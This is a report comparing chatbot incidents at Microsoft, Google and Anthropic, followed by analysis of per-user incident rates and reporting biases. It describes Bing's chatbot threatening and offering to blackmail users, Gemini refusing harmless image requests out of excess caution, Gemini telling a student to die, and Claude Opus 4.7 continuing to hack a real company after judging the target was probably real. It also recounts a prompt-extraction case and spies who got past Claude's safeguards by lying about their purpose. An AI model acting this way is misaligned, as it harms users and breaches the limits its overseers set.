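Most of OpenAI's earlier consumer incidents were of a different kind. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for about 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the bug to an open-source library, not the language model. Privacy problems returned later, when search engines indexed conversations users had shared by link.

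OpenAI had offered a ChatGPT voice called Sky since September 2023. In May 2024, a demonstration of GPT-4o drew attention to the voice, and the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to license her own, complained that Sky sounded like her. OpenAI suspended Sky but maintained that the voice belonged to someone else.

The disputes of 2026 raise a harder question about privacy. On 10 February, an attacker killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had earlier flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, and the company reviewed them and banned the account. It did not tell the police, because it judged that there was no credible and imminent threat. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families filed seven lawsuits in April accusing OpenAI of negligence. *OpenAI Back in Court Over Canada School Shooter's Use of ChatGPT*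 (O'Brien and Khan, 2026) describes later litigation over the shooter's conversations in the weeks and months before the attack.

Victims' families have made similar claims about an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. They allege that the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, discussed mass shootings and firearms with ChatGPT and that OpenAI failed to act. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

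The Canadian case is more difficult for OpenAI because its staff had seen the conversations and considered them serious enough to ban the user. Whether they should have called the police depends on how many other users write similar things and never hurt anyone. A lower threshold for reporting users might have alerted police before the attack, but it would also send police to people who were writing fiction or venting, and might discourage people in crisis from talking openly.

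## Google, Microsoft and Anthropic: incidents at three other developers

xAI, Meta and OpenAI attract attention because each had a famous scandal. Comparing only those three can't show whether other developers did better, because their scandals are the reason for looking at them in the first place. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic offered similar chatbots in the same years, and all three had incidents too. In some the model behaved badly by itself. In others people deliberately misused it, or a fault in the surrounding software spoiled its answers.

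| Incident | Who found it | Main source | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's threats, February 2023 | Users and journalists | Model's conduct | Yes, in 2024 |
| Gemini's historical images, February 2024 | Users | Model's conduct, after Google's tuning | No comparable scandal |
| AI Overviews' false advice, May 2024 | Users | Model's conduct | Yes |
| Gemini telling a student to die, November 2024 | The student | Model's conduct | No well-known repeat |
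| Criminal misuse of Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Users' misuse | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | Users' misuse | Followed earlier criminal misuse |
| Claude's degraded answers, August and September 2025 | Users | Software faults | Yes, from other causes |

### Microsoft: Bing Chat's threats

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. OpenAI had built the underlying model, an early version of GPT-4. Within two weeks, Microsoft had given more than one million people access to the preview, according to its post *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*.

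Marvin von Hagen, a German student, quickly got Bing's chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its confidential instructions. He posted them on Twitter. Five days later, he asked Bing what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, it listed correct personal details and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". Bing also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the message. It repeatedly told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. Bing had no means of carrying out its threats, so the likely harm was distress. The AIID groups the TIME article and six other reports under one incident.

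Microsoft gave two causes in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. In conversations of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend".

Two days later the company capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, and limited users to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation. A chatbot's replies normally depend on the earlier messages, so clearing them also removes any hostility that has built up. The cap made little difference to most people, because only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to Microsoft. Bing also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

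Microsoft imposed the cap to contain the problem and soon relaxed it. It first raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

Von Hagen's hostile answer seems to have come in reply to a simple question, so the length of a conversation doesn't explain every case. Bing could search the web and may have found his posts about Sydney, since it accused him of trying to expose its secrets. 80,000 Hours suspects that Grok picked up its Hitler persona in a similar way.

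The explanation about tone also matters for judging xAI, because Microsoft publicly warned in February 2023 that a chatbot that matches its users' tone can turn hostile. More than two years later, in instructions it has since retired, xAI explicitly told Grok to match users' tone in a public setting where people were trying to provoke it.

Microsoft reported in the same post that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI answers were "thumbs up". Threats to a few users would barely change that figure. OpenAI had similarly reassuring evidence when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

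### What Microsoft knew before the launch

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained on the company's support forum that Sydney had become rude and called her "irrelevant and doomed". When she warned that she might report it, the bot replied that nobody would listen to her. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine but noted that they resembled those Roose and others received the following February.

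Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied on the forum and asked whether the complaint was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first said that nobody had complained during a year of testing in several countries. He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

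Microsoft said the Indian tests used earlier models, so Gupta may have been talking to a different system from the one it launched. But at least some of the tests involved GPT-4. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had tried an early version in India without approval from the "deployment safety board", a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Microsoft denied the claim when Roose (2024) first reported it, then confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early GPT-4 before the board reviewed it. Kokotajlo also said the board learned of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider release.

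OpenAI urged Microsoft to slow down the Bing launch, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. OpenAI's staff reportedly warned that the model needed more training and that reducing its inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time.

Microsoft's executives defended the launch by saying that only public use could reveal such problems. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". In Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream*, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company had done a lot of safety work first but could not do all of it in the lab.

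Users do think of things that testers don't, but Microsoft had already tried Sydney outside the lab, and users in India had reported the problem. Either the company had no reliable way to get their complaints to the people who decided on the launch, or those people didn't act on them. Microsoft also had its experience with Tay in 2016 and OpenAI's warning, so the case that it was careless is strong.

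The problem recurred about a year later, after Microsoft had renamed the bot Copilot. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Copilot had told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft said some users had deliberately tried to get round its safeguards, and it strengthened its filters. The Copilot incidents in Atherton's roundup for late 2025 involved data security instead. In one, Copilot reportedly revealed stored copies of code after its owners had made it private. In another, it could summarise a company's files without leaving the usual record of who had accessed them.

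### Google: Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google let Gemini users create images of people and, as a precaution, tuned the feature to show a range of ethnicities. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

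Google explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that users who ask for football players probably want a varied group, but those who ask for a particular kind of person or a historical scene want an accurate picture. Google's tuning hadn't accounted for requests that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

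Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Michigan Public reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the answers were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. Google began restoring images of people in August 2024, starting with paying users and a newer image model, and no comparable scandal followed.

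Google was careless, because a tester could have found this problem by asking for a few historical scenes. But Google had considered the risk of bias and overcorrected, whereas Microsoft had launched despite complaints about the same behaviour that later caused trouble. Safeguards can create new failures, so companies have to test them as well as the model.

### Google: false advice in search results

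On 14 May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, written summaries above its search results, to users across the United States. Users posted some absurd summaries online, including one that advised adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick and another that recommended eating at least one small rock a day.

Google's system retrieves web pages related to a question, and a language model summarises them. The summary can therefore match its source and still be wrong. The advice to put glue on pizza came from an old joke on Reddit, and the advice to eat rocks came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

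Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, gave the company's explanation on 30 May. She said there was little serious writing about how many rocks to eat, so the system had drawn on satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. In other cases, the system had misinterpreted a question or treated sarcastic forum posts as serious. Reid also said that some of the most widely shared screenshots were fake.

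Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice, and tighter limits on health summaries. These changes address the stated causes more directly than Microsoft's cap on conversations did.

Reid wrote that Google had found violations of its content policies in fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Companies seldom publish a rate like this, but it doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong, because an answer can give bad advice without breaking a content policy.

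Reid said that Google had tested the feature extensively before launch, but that nothing compared with having millions of people use it. Microsoft had made much the same defence. It is more persuasive in Google's case, because few testers would think to ask about eating rocks. But search engineers know the web is full of jokes, and a system that gives advice needs some way to recognise them.

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews was still giving misleading health information. It had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that specialists called dangerous. Google removed some of the summaries that the newspaper had questioned. Patients may find such errors harder to spot than the jokes of 2024, because the advice sounds plausible.

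### Google: the reply to a student

In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. After a series of ordinary questions, the chatbot told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. The student and his sister, who was with him, described the exchange to CBS News. The conversation was available through a public link and showed no obvious attempt to provoke the model.

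Google said language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this one had broken its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It didn't say what had caused the reply or what it had changed. Describing the reply as non-sensical is unconvincing, because it was fluent and aimed directly at the user. Without knowing the cause, outsiders can't tell whether Google fixed the problem or whether such replies were so rare that nobody reported another.

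Gemini continued to fail in other ways. Atherton lists an alleged sexual role-play with an account registered to a minor, a coding tool that reportedly deleted a user's files, and a loop in which the model repeatedly insulted itself. The first resembles what journalists found at Meta. It is only one allegation, and nobody has shown that Google's rules permitted the behaviour, but it suggests that safeguards for minors could fail at Google as well as at Meta.

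### Anthropic: criminal misuse and espionage

Anthropic's best-known incidents of 2025 involved people who used Claude to harm others. Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself, which raises its incident count relative to companies that publish less.

A report in April described four operations that the company had detected in March, according to the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page. Their operators used Claude to:

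- run more than 100 social media bots for paying clients;
- collect and test leaked passwords for security cameras;
- deceive job seekers in Eastern Europe;
- develop malware that was beyond the user's own skills.

Anthropic banned the accounts but could not confirm whether anyone had put the results to use. The AIID filed all four as one incident.

A second report, in August, covered more serious cases. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude* page, they involved extortion, ransomware sales and North Korean workers who obtained technology jobs by fraud. Anthropic said the extortionist had targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, government agencies and religious institutions.

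Anthropic detected a spying campaign in mid-September and disclosed it on 13 November. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and stole data from several. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators got round the model's safeguards by misleading it about the purpose of their requests. Anthropic said it banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities.

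The OECD entry notes that some security experts were sceptical, and critics complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for others to check its account. The AIID holds 34 reports on the campaign, but most repeat that account without independently confirming it. Anthropic also had mixed interests in publishing, because the disclosure was embarrassing but advertised how capable Claude had become.

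The criminals and spies were responsible for their own attacks, but Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop them. The New Mexico judge's reasoning about foreseeable misuse applies here too, because Anthropic had described such misuse in two reports before it disclosed the espionage. Banning accounts stops a particular group for a while, but other groups can open new accounts. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also reported misuse of their models, so the problem was not specific to Claude.

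### Anthropic: three software faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving money by running a weaker model. The company's post-mortem of 17 September denied this and blamed three faults in the software that runs Claude:

1. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
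2. From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made the model choose very unlikely words or characters. An English question could produce an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in it.
3. A code change deployed the same day exposed a hidden fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

The faults overlapped and affected different servers in different ways, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes, and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service.

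This was a detailed post-mortem for a comparatively mild problem. The problem might not count as an incident under the AIID's definition, because Anthropic identified no particular person harmed by the bad answers. Anthropic also shared a weakness with OpenAI, since both companies' test results looked acceptable while users could see that something was wrong. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes.

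Claude's answers got worse again in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code. In April, Anthropic published an account that traced the decline to product changes, including a lower default setting for how much the model reasoned. The causes were new, but users had again noticed the decline before the company explained it.

### Claude's own conduct and its smaller audience

Claude also made harmful mistakes when nobody was misusing it. In May 2025, Anthropic's lawyers admitted that Claude had given the wrong title and authors in a citation in a copyright case, and that their manual check had missed the errors. The AI Incident Database also links Claude to an incident in which several models allegedly endorsed suicide as an option for a distressed user, and to the exposure of shared chats that affected several companies.

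More serious examples followed in 2026, when Anthropic and the security company Irregular tested Claude's hacking abilities on targets that were supposed to be fictional. According to the AI Incident Database, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company with a matching web address and gained access to its data, and in four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. An internal research model also broke into a real company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the system was real. The test set-up was partly at fault because it let the models reach the live internet, but Opus 4.7's decision to continue was the model's own conduct, not misuse by a criminal.

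Anthropic's record for 2023 to 2025 contains few of the consumer scandals seen at OpenAI and Meta. One reason is that Claude had a much smaller consumer audience, which Anthropic restricts to adults. People also used Claude more heavily for programming, which accounted for about 36% of conversations in the Claude app in a usage study that Anthropic published in September 2025. A study by OpenAI and academic economists that month found that about 4% of ChatGPT messages were about programming.

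Claude and ChatGPT differed less in how often people used them for emotional support than in audience size. Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the ChatGPT study. The categories aren't identical, but ChatGPT would have many more conversations with people in crisis because of its far larger audience, even if they made up a smaller share of its use. The lack of a well-known case like Adam Raine's at Anthropic in those years is therefore weak evidence that Claude would have handled his conversations better.

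## How often incidents happen once users and reporting are counted

ChatGPT has many times more users than Claude or Grok, so a fair comparison of the companies has to account for usage. ChatGPT has the most recorded incidents but fewer per user than Grok or Claude, and Gemini has the fewest per user of the four. Neither the ranking by total nor the ranking per user is reliable, because the counts are small, the user figures measure different things, and the public learns about some companies' failures much more easily than others'.

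### Three counts, three rankings

Cybernews counted 346 AIID records for 2025, of which 35 named ChatGPT and 11 each named Grok, Claude and Gemini. The total is uncertain, as the website Globaia cites Stanford University's AI Index for 362 AIID incidents in the same year.

Most of the 346 records name no AI product. According to Voice&Data, 179 of them involved a faked voice, image or video, and the victim of a cloned voice usually can't tell whose software produced it. The four chatbots account for at most 68 records, so at least 278 name none of them. If 5% of those 278 involved one company's model, that model's count would rise by about 14, which would more than double the figure for Grok, Claude or Gemini.

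The 35 records for ChatGPT range from copyright disputes in German courts to the effects of long conversations on users' mental health. Anyone using them to judge how dangerous ChatGPT is to talk to would first have to exclude the copyright cases.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts incidents by developer instead of by product. Among incidents since 2015 that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. Meta's second place partly reflects scams that circulate on Facebook and Instagram, whichever company's model the scammers used. The initiative's tracker lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all incidents. That share may well grow, because people who commit fraud have good reason to hide their tools, and the initiative attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across the whole collection.

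A third count, *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was linked to the most, followed by OpenAI. Among the other companies that don't file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, TikTok, Anthropic and X were linked to the most.

Alphabet leads this count while Gemini trails ChatGPT in Cybernews' count because the two studies measure different things. *Whose Risks Count?* took 6,129 of its incidents from the OECD monitor and attributed every subsidiary's actions to its parent company. For example, it links Alphabet to an incident unrelated to how Gemini behaves in conversation, in which a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

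### Dividing the 2025 counts by users

Cybernews' figures are the most convenient for a rough calculation, because they cover a single year and concern products with known audiences. The user figures come from several places:

- Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT at about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, in line with OpenAI's own statement that autumn that it had more than 800 million.
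- Alphabet told investors in October 2025 that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users.
- Grok had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to a share-sale filing by its parent company, SpaceX, that Social Media Today reported.
- AI Magazine (2025) gave Claude 16 million monthly users in 2025. This is a trade press figure, not one from Anthropic.

| Product | Records in 2025 | Users | Records per 100 million users | Range from chance alone |
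|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11 | 650 million monthly | 1.7 | 0.8–3.1 |
| ChatGPT | 35 | 850 million weekly | 4.1 | 2.8–5.8 |
| Grok | 11 | 117 million monthly | 9.4 | 4.3–17 |
| Claude | 11 | 16 million monthly | 69 | 31–125 |

On these figures, Grok has about twice as many records per user as ChatGPT, Claude has about 17 times as many, and Gemini has less than half as many. If records were proportional to users, ChatGPT's 35 records would imply about 27 for Gemini, 5 for Grok and fewer than one for Claude.

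The last column accounts for chance variation. A product that averages 11 incidents a year will have more in some years and fewer in others. If incidents happen independently, a count of 11 is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 5 to 20, and a count of 35 with one of 24 to 49. The ranges for Grok and ChatGPT overlap, as do those for ChatGPT and Gemini, though only slightly. The true ranges are wider because incidents aren't all independent, since one faulty update or one law firm can produce several records.

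Mixing weekly and monthly figures has a limited effect on the comparison. Because a product has at least as many monthly users as weekly ones, ChatGPT's rate per monthly user would be somewhat lower than 4.1. This would widen its advantage over Grok and Claude and narrow its gap with Gemini, but ChatGPT would need more than two billion monthly users to match Gemini's rate.

Audience size can therefore explain only some of the differences in the raw count. ChatGPT's large audience can easily account for its lead, but Gemini has an audience of the same order and less than a third as many records. Google may have been more careful, people may confide in Gemini less, or journalists may think of ChatGPT first when they write about chatbots, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

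### Why Claude's rate depends on the choice of denominator

Most of the gap that makes Claude's rate look alarming comes from the figure of 16 million users. Click Vision, a website that compiles statistics, lists 30 million monthly users for Claude in mid-2025 and 7.4 million users of its mobile app that December. With those figures, the rate would be 37 or 149 records per 100 million users. Neither user count comes from Anthropic, and they differ by a factor of four.

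A single source that covers several products gives a more consistent comparison. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% will use Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude. Dividing each product's 2025 records by its percentage gives 1.2 records per percentage point for ChatGPT, 0.5 for Gemini and 2.0 for Claude. The order stays the same, but Claude's rate is now 1.7 times ChatGPT's instead of 17 times. This comparison is also flawed, because it uses worldwide incidents but only American users, and 2025 incidents but a 2026 forecast. Still, switching between two reasonable measures of audience changed the ratio tenfold, so the original ratio is too sensitive to that choice to be reliable.

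The number of chat users is also a poor measure of how much Claude is used. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to EMARKETER, and many people use Claude through another company's software without opening an Anthropic account. Google builds its models into its search engine, so the Gemini app's user count leaves out people who see AI-written answers only when they search.

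The user figures also go out of date quickly, especially Claude's. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* reported that more than a million people a day were signing up by March 2026. At that pace, one month's sign-ups would exceed Claude's whole audience in the table, though many of the newcomers may soon have left. PYMNTS's *AI’s Push for Consumer Scale and Enterprise Infrastructure* put ChatGPT at 910 million weekly users by early 2026, an increase of only 7%. The month in which users are counted therefore affects Claude's incident rate far more than ChatGPT's.

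### When the people harmed aren't users

For some incidents, the number of users is the wrong denominator. The women and children whose photos people altered with Grok didn't need to have used it, and anyone on X could come across its antisemitic replies in July 2025. X had 520 million users in December 2025, and dividing Grok's 11 records by that number gives 2.1 per 100 million, about half of ChatGPT's rate. This understates Grok's rate, because many people on X never see its replies. The number of people exposed to the public bot lies somewhere between Grok's user count, which gives it a higher rate than ChatGPT, and X's, which gives it a lower one.

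Anthropic's misuse cases show another problem with per-user rates. A small group of spies used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and the danger depended on the spies' skill and the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. If Anthropic had had ten times as many ordinary customers, the attack would have been no more likely and no less harmful, but it would have added 90% less to Claude's per-user rate.

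Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to apply their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams. The method assumes that risk builds up as people use a system, but attackers don't disclose how often they try, and nobody reports the attempts that fail. The researchers classed the trends in both kinds of harm as impossible to determine.

### Which failures become public

The reporting rate differs between companies partly because some chatbots reply in public. Anyone could screenshot Grok's posts on X. The AI Incident Database's *xAI* page lists 34 press reports on Grok's antisemitic posts and 29 on the sexualised images it posted in replies.

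Private conversations usually come to light only through a separate event, such as a leak. In August 2025 a design flaw in Grok's sharing feature let search engines index more than 370,000 conversations, according to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Leaks Hundreds of Thousands of User Conversations via Search Engines* (2025). Some contained dangerous instructions that Grok had written, which journalists could not have seen before the leak.

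Incidents also become public through lawsuits. The AI Incident Database includes the case of Michael Lines, a Californian who allegedly spent weeks in March 2025 discussing religious delusions with GPT-4o after telling it that he had bipolar disorder. His complaint alleges that the chatbot supported his belief that he was Jesus and failed to redirect him when he said he intended to kill himself. He took an overdose and survived. Without the lawsuit, the conversations would probably not have become public.

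The third route is disclosure by the company, and here the developers differ a great deal. The Future of Life Institute looked for public reports on how people had misused each company's models:

| Developer | Misuse reports the institute found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight between February 2024 and October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Two in 2025, plus regular figures on banned accounts |
| Google | One, in January 2025 |
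| Meta | Quarterly reports on its social platforms, none on its AI models |
| xAI | None |

Each report can add to its publisher's incident count. The AI Incident Database lists four records with 2025 dates on its Anthropic page. Two come from Anthropic's own reports on misuse, including the spying campaign. A third concerns the wrong citation that Anthropic's lawyers admitted in court. The fourth covers chats that leaked through the sharing features of several companies' products, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok. In three of the four, the public learned of the problem because Anthropic or its lawyers acknowledged it. That proportion may differ for the 11 Claude incidents Cybernews counted, which include records this page doesn't list.

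OpenAI's disclosures also add to its own incident count. When it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) created a record from the estimate. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real systems.

xAI's silence has the opposite effect. Criminals may have used Grok as often as they used Claude, in proportion to its audience, but with no reports from xAI the databases would contain little trace of it. The public bot makes Grok's record look worse than a private chatbot's would, while the lack of misuse reports makes it look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

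The number of press reports does not measure how many people a failure affected. The spying campaign and Grok's antisemitic posts each drew 34 reports, while the leak of shared chats drew five, although it exposed more than 100,000 conversations. The AIID counts that leak as one incident and adds one record to the total of every company involved, however many of its users were affected. For a company with 11 records, one shared incident is 9% of the total.

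Grok's rate in the table is 2.3 times ChatGPT's. If Grok's harmful events were also 2.3 times as likely to enter the database, the two products would be equally safe by this measure. A public reply is surely much more likely to be noticed than a private one, so correcting for reporting could close the gap or even reverse it.

### Late reports

Counts for a recent year also keep growing. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date when a harm began with the date under which a database listed it. Where both were known, the typical gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it exceeded 485 days. Atherton likewise notes that some events added in late 2025 had surfaced belatedly or had waited to be processed.

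The delay depends on the kind of harm. Abraham and colleagues found an average of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise an average without moving a median. Still, the difference suggests that highly visible harms are recorded almost at once.

Reporting delays also bias comparisons between companies. Journalists reported Grok's posts within hours, so the count for 2025 already includes them. Harms in private ChatGPT conversations often become public only when a family finds the messages and a lawyer files a complaint, which may take a year or more, so OpenAI's total for 2025 will probably grow more than xAI's.

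### Self-driving cars as a test of press-based counts

The AIID's monthly counts of self-driving incidents barely correlate with California's mandatory collision reports. Abraham and colleagues also ran a more lenient test of whether the AIID could show what stage a risk had reached.

They defined six stages, from no known incidents through rapid growth to a steady level that companies have or haven't brought under control. They then applied the same rules to both sources for each month from 2019 to early 2025. The two sources gave the same stage in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Researchers usually express such a result as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

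**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A large part of the problem was missing data. The AIID had no self-driving incidents in 54% of the months, whereas the state recorded at least one collision every month. A statistical search for turning points found five in the state's data and three in the AIID's, and only two coincided. The AIID's data showed no sign of the changes that the researchers attribute to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

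The researchers did better than the formulas by reading the AIID's reports and using what they knew about the industry. They identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit after an accident in October 2023. They argue that experts can therefore draw sound conclusions from incident reports. But the researchers already knew how the industry had developed, an advantage that experts judging a new technology wouldn't have.

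Incident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of use. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of AIID incidents with self-driving cars stayed roughly flat, while the mileage that companies reported to California rose. Incidents per million miles therefore appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Car crashes happen in public and often involve the police, so a press-based database that tracks their timing this badly is unlikely to do better on incidents in private conversations.

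### Estimating harmful conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues avoided relying on press reports when they estimated how often chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide and self-harm. They used the AIID only for a minimum figure and built the estimate itself from usage data, as follows:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
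2. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI sites, which fell from about 75% to 60%, to estimate the audience of all chatbots. They assumed that 18% of these people were American. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of users each week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.
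4. They multiplied the result by the share of bad answers, which they derived from OpenAI's tests. It fell from 60% for most of the period to 8% in the last three months.

These assumptions give about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024, of which 31,000 got a bad answer. For December 2025 they give about 365,000 a week, of which 29,000 got a bad answer. The weekly number of bad answers was therefore about the same, although there were seven times as many conversations. The annual total of bad answers still rose, from 2.4 million to 4 million, because use grew rapidly in 2025 and most of the improvement came late in the year.

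The absolute numbers are probably too high for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI measured the share of bad answers on conversations it called "challenging", which are presumably harder to handle well. The trend is more trustworthy, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own models, and no outsider can repeat the measurement without access to the conversations.

The harm rate fell while exposure grew in only 58.6% of simulation runs, which allowed each estimate of harm to be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. Both rose in 9.8% of runs, and the rest gave no clear answer.

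The AIID had 12 matching records for 2025, or one for roughly every 330,000 estimated bad answers. Six described an individual person, three came from safety tests, and three were broad accounts such as OpenAI's own statistics. Both of the matching records for 2024 described individuals. The number of records therefore rose sixfold, but the number of individual cases rose threefold, the same as the estimated growth in conversations. With so few cases, the similar growth may be a coincidence.

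This method can't rank the developers because it applies ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. If each company published that share and the proportion of bad answers, judged by the same standard, anyone could easily compare their harm rates.

### Incidents and use across the whole industry

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use, following the standard measure of road safety, deaths per mile driven. Since no single series covers either incidents or use well, the study combined several into an index of incidents and an index of use, with each series set to 1 in 2023.

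The incident index averaged lawsuits, AIID records on generative AI, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as the numbers of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combined the audiences of ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on model access. The study gave business spending double weight to balance the consumer figures.

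By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen by about 80% in two years. When the researchers removed any one series, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. When they removed two at a time, the ratio fell in all but one combination. It rose when only the companies' own disclosures remained, which the researchers attribute to those disclosures having almost no data for 2023.

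The agreement between the different versions is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the series could share the same bias. If the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, as the study suggests it may, recorded incidents would grow more slowly than use even if the technology were no safer. Leaving out one series at a time can't detect an error that affects several of them.

The study's comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The true improvement may be larger, since better detection would raise the count. The figures also include harm that OpenAI prevented, such as content it removed, so they aren't a count of people hurt.

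The study presents its findings as descriptive because it has only three annual data points. It states that the two indexes can't give an absolute rate of incidents, and that the ratio contains no information about how the losses are distributed. An industry could have fewer incidents per use and still have a growing number of deaths, if use grew fast enough or the remaining incidents were worse.

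The OECD reports a similar trend in the news, where coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. This could mean that AI is becoming safer relative to its importance, or simply that journalists now have many more AI stories to write about.

### What companies must report and to whom

Laws in Europe and the United States could eventually replace press reports with something better, but the current ones mostly inform governments.

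| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
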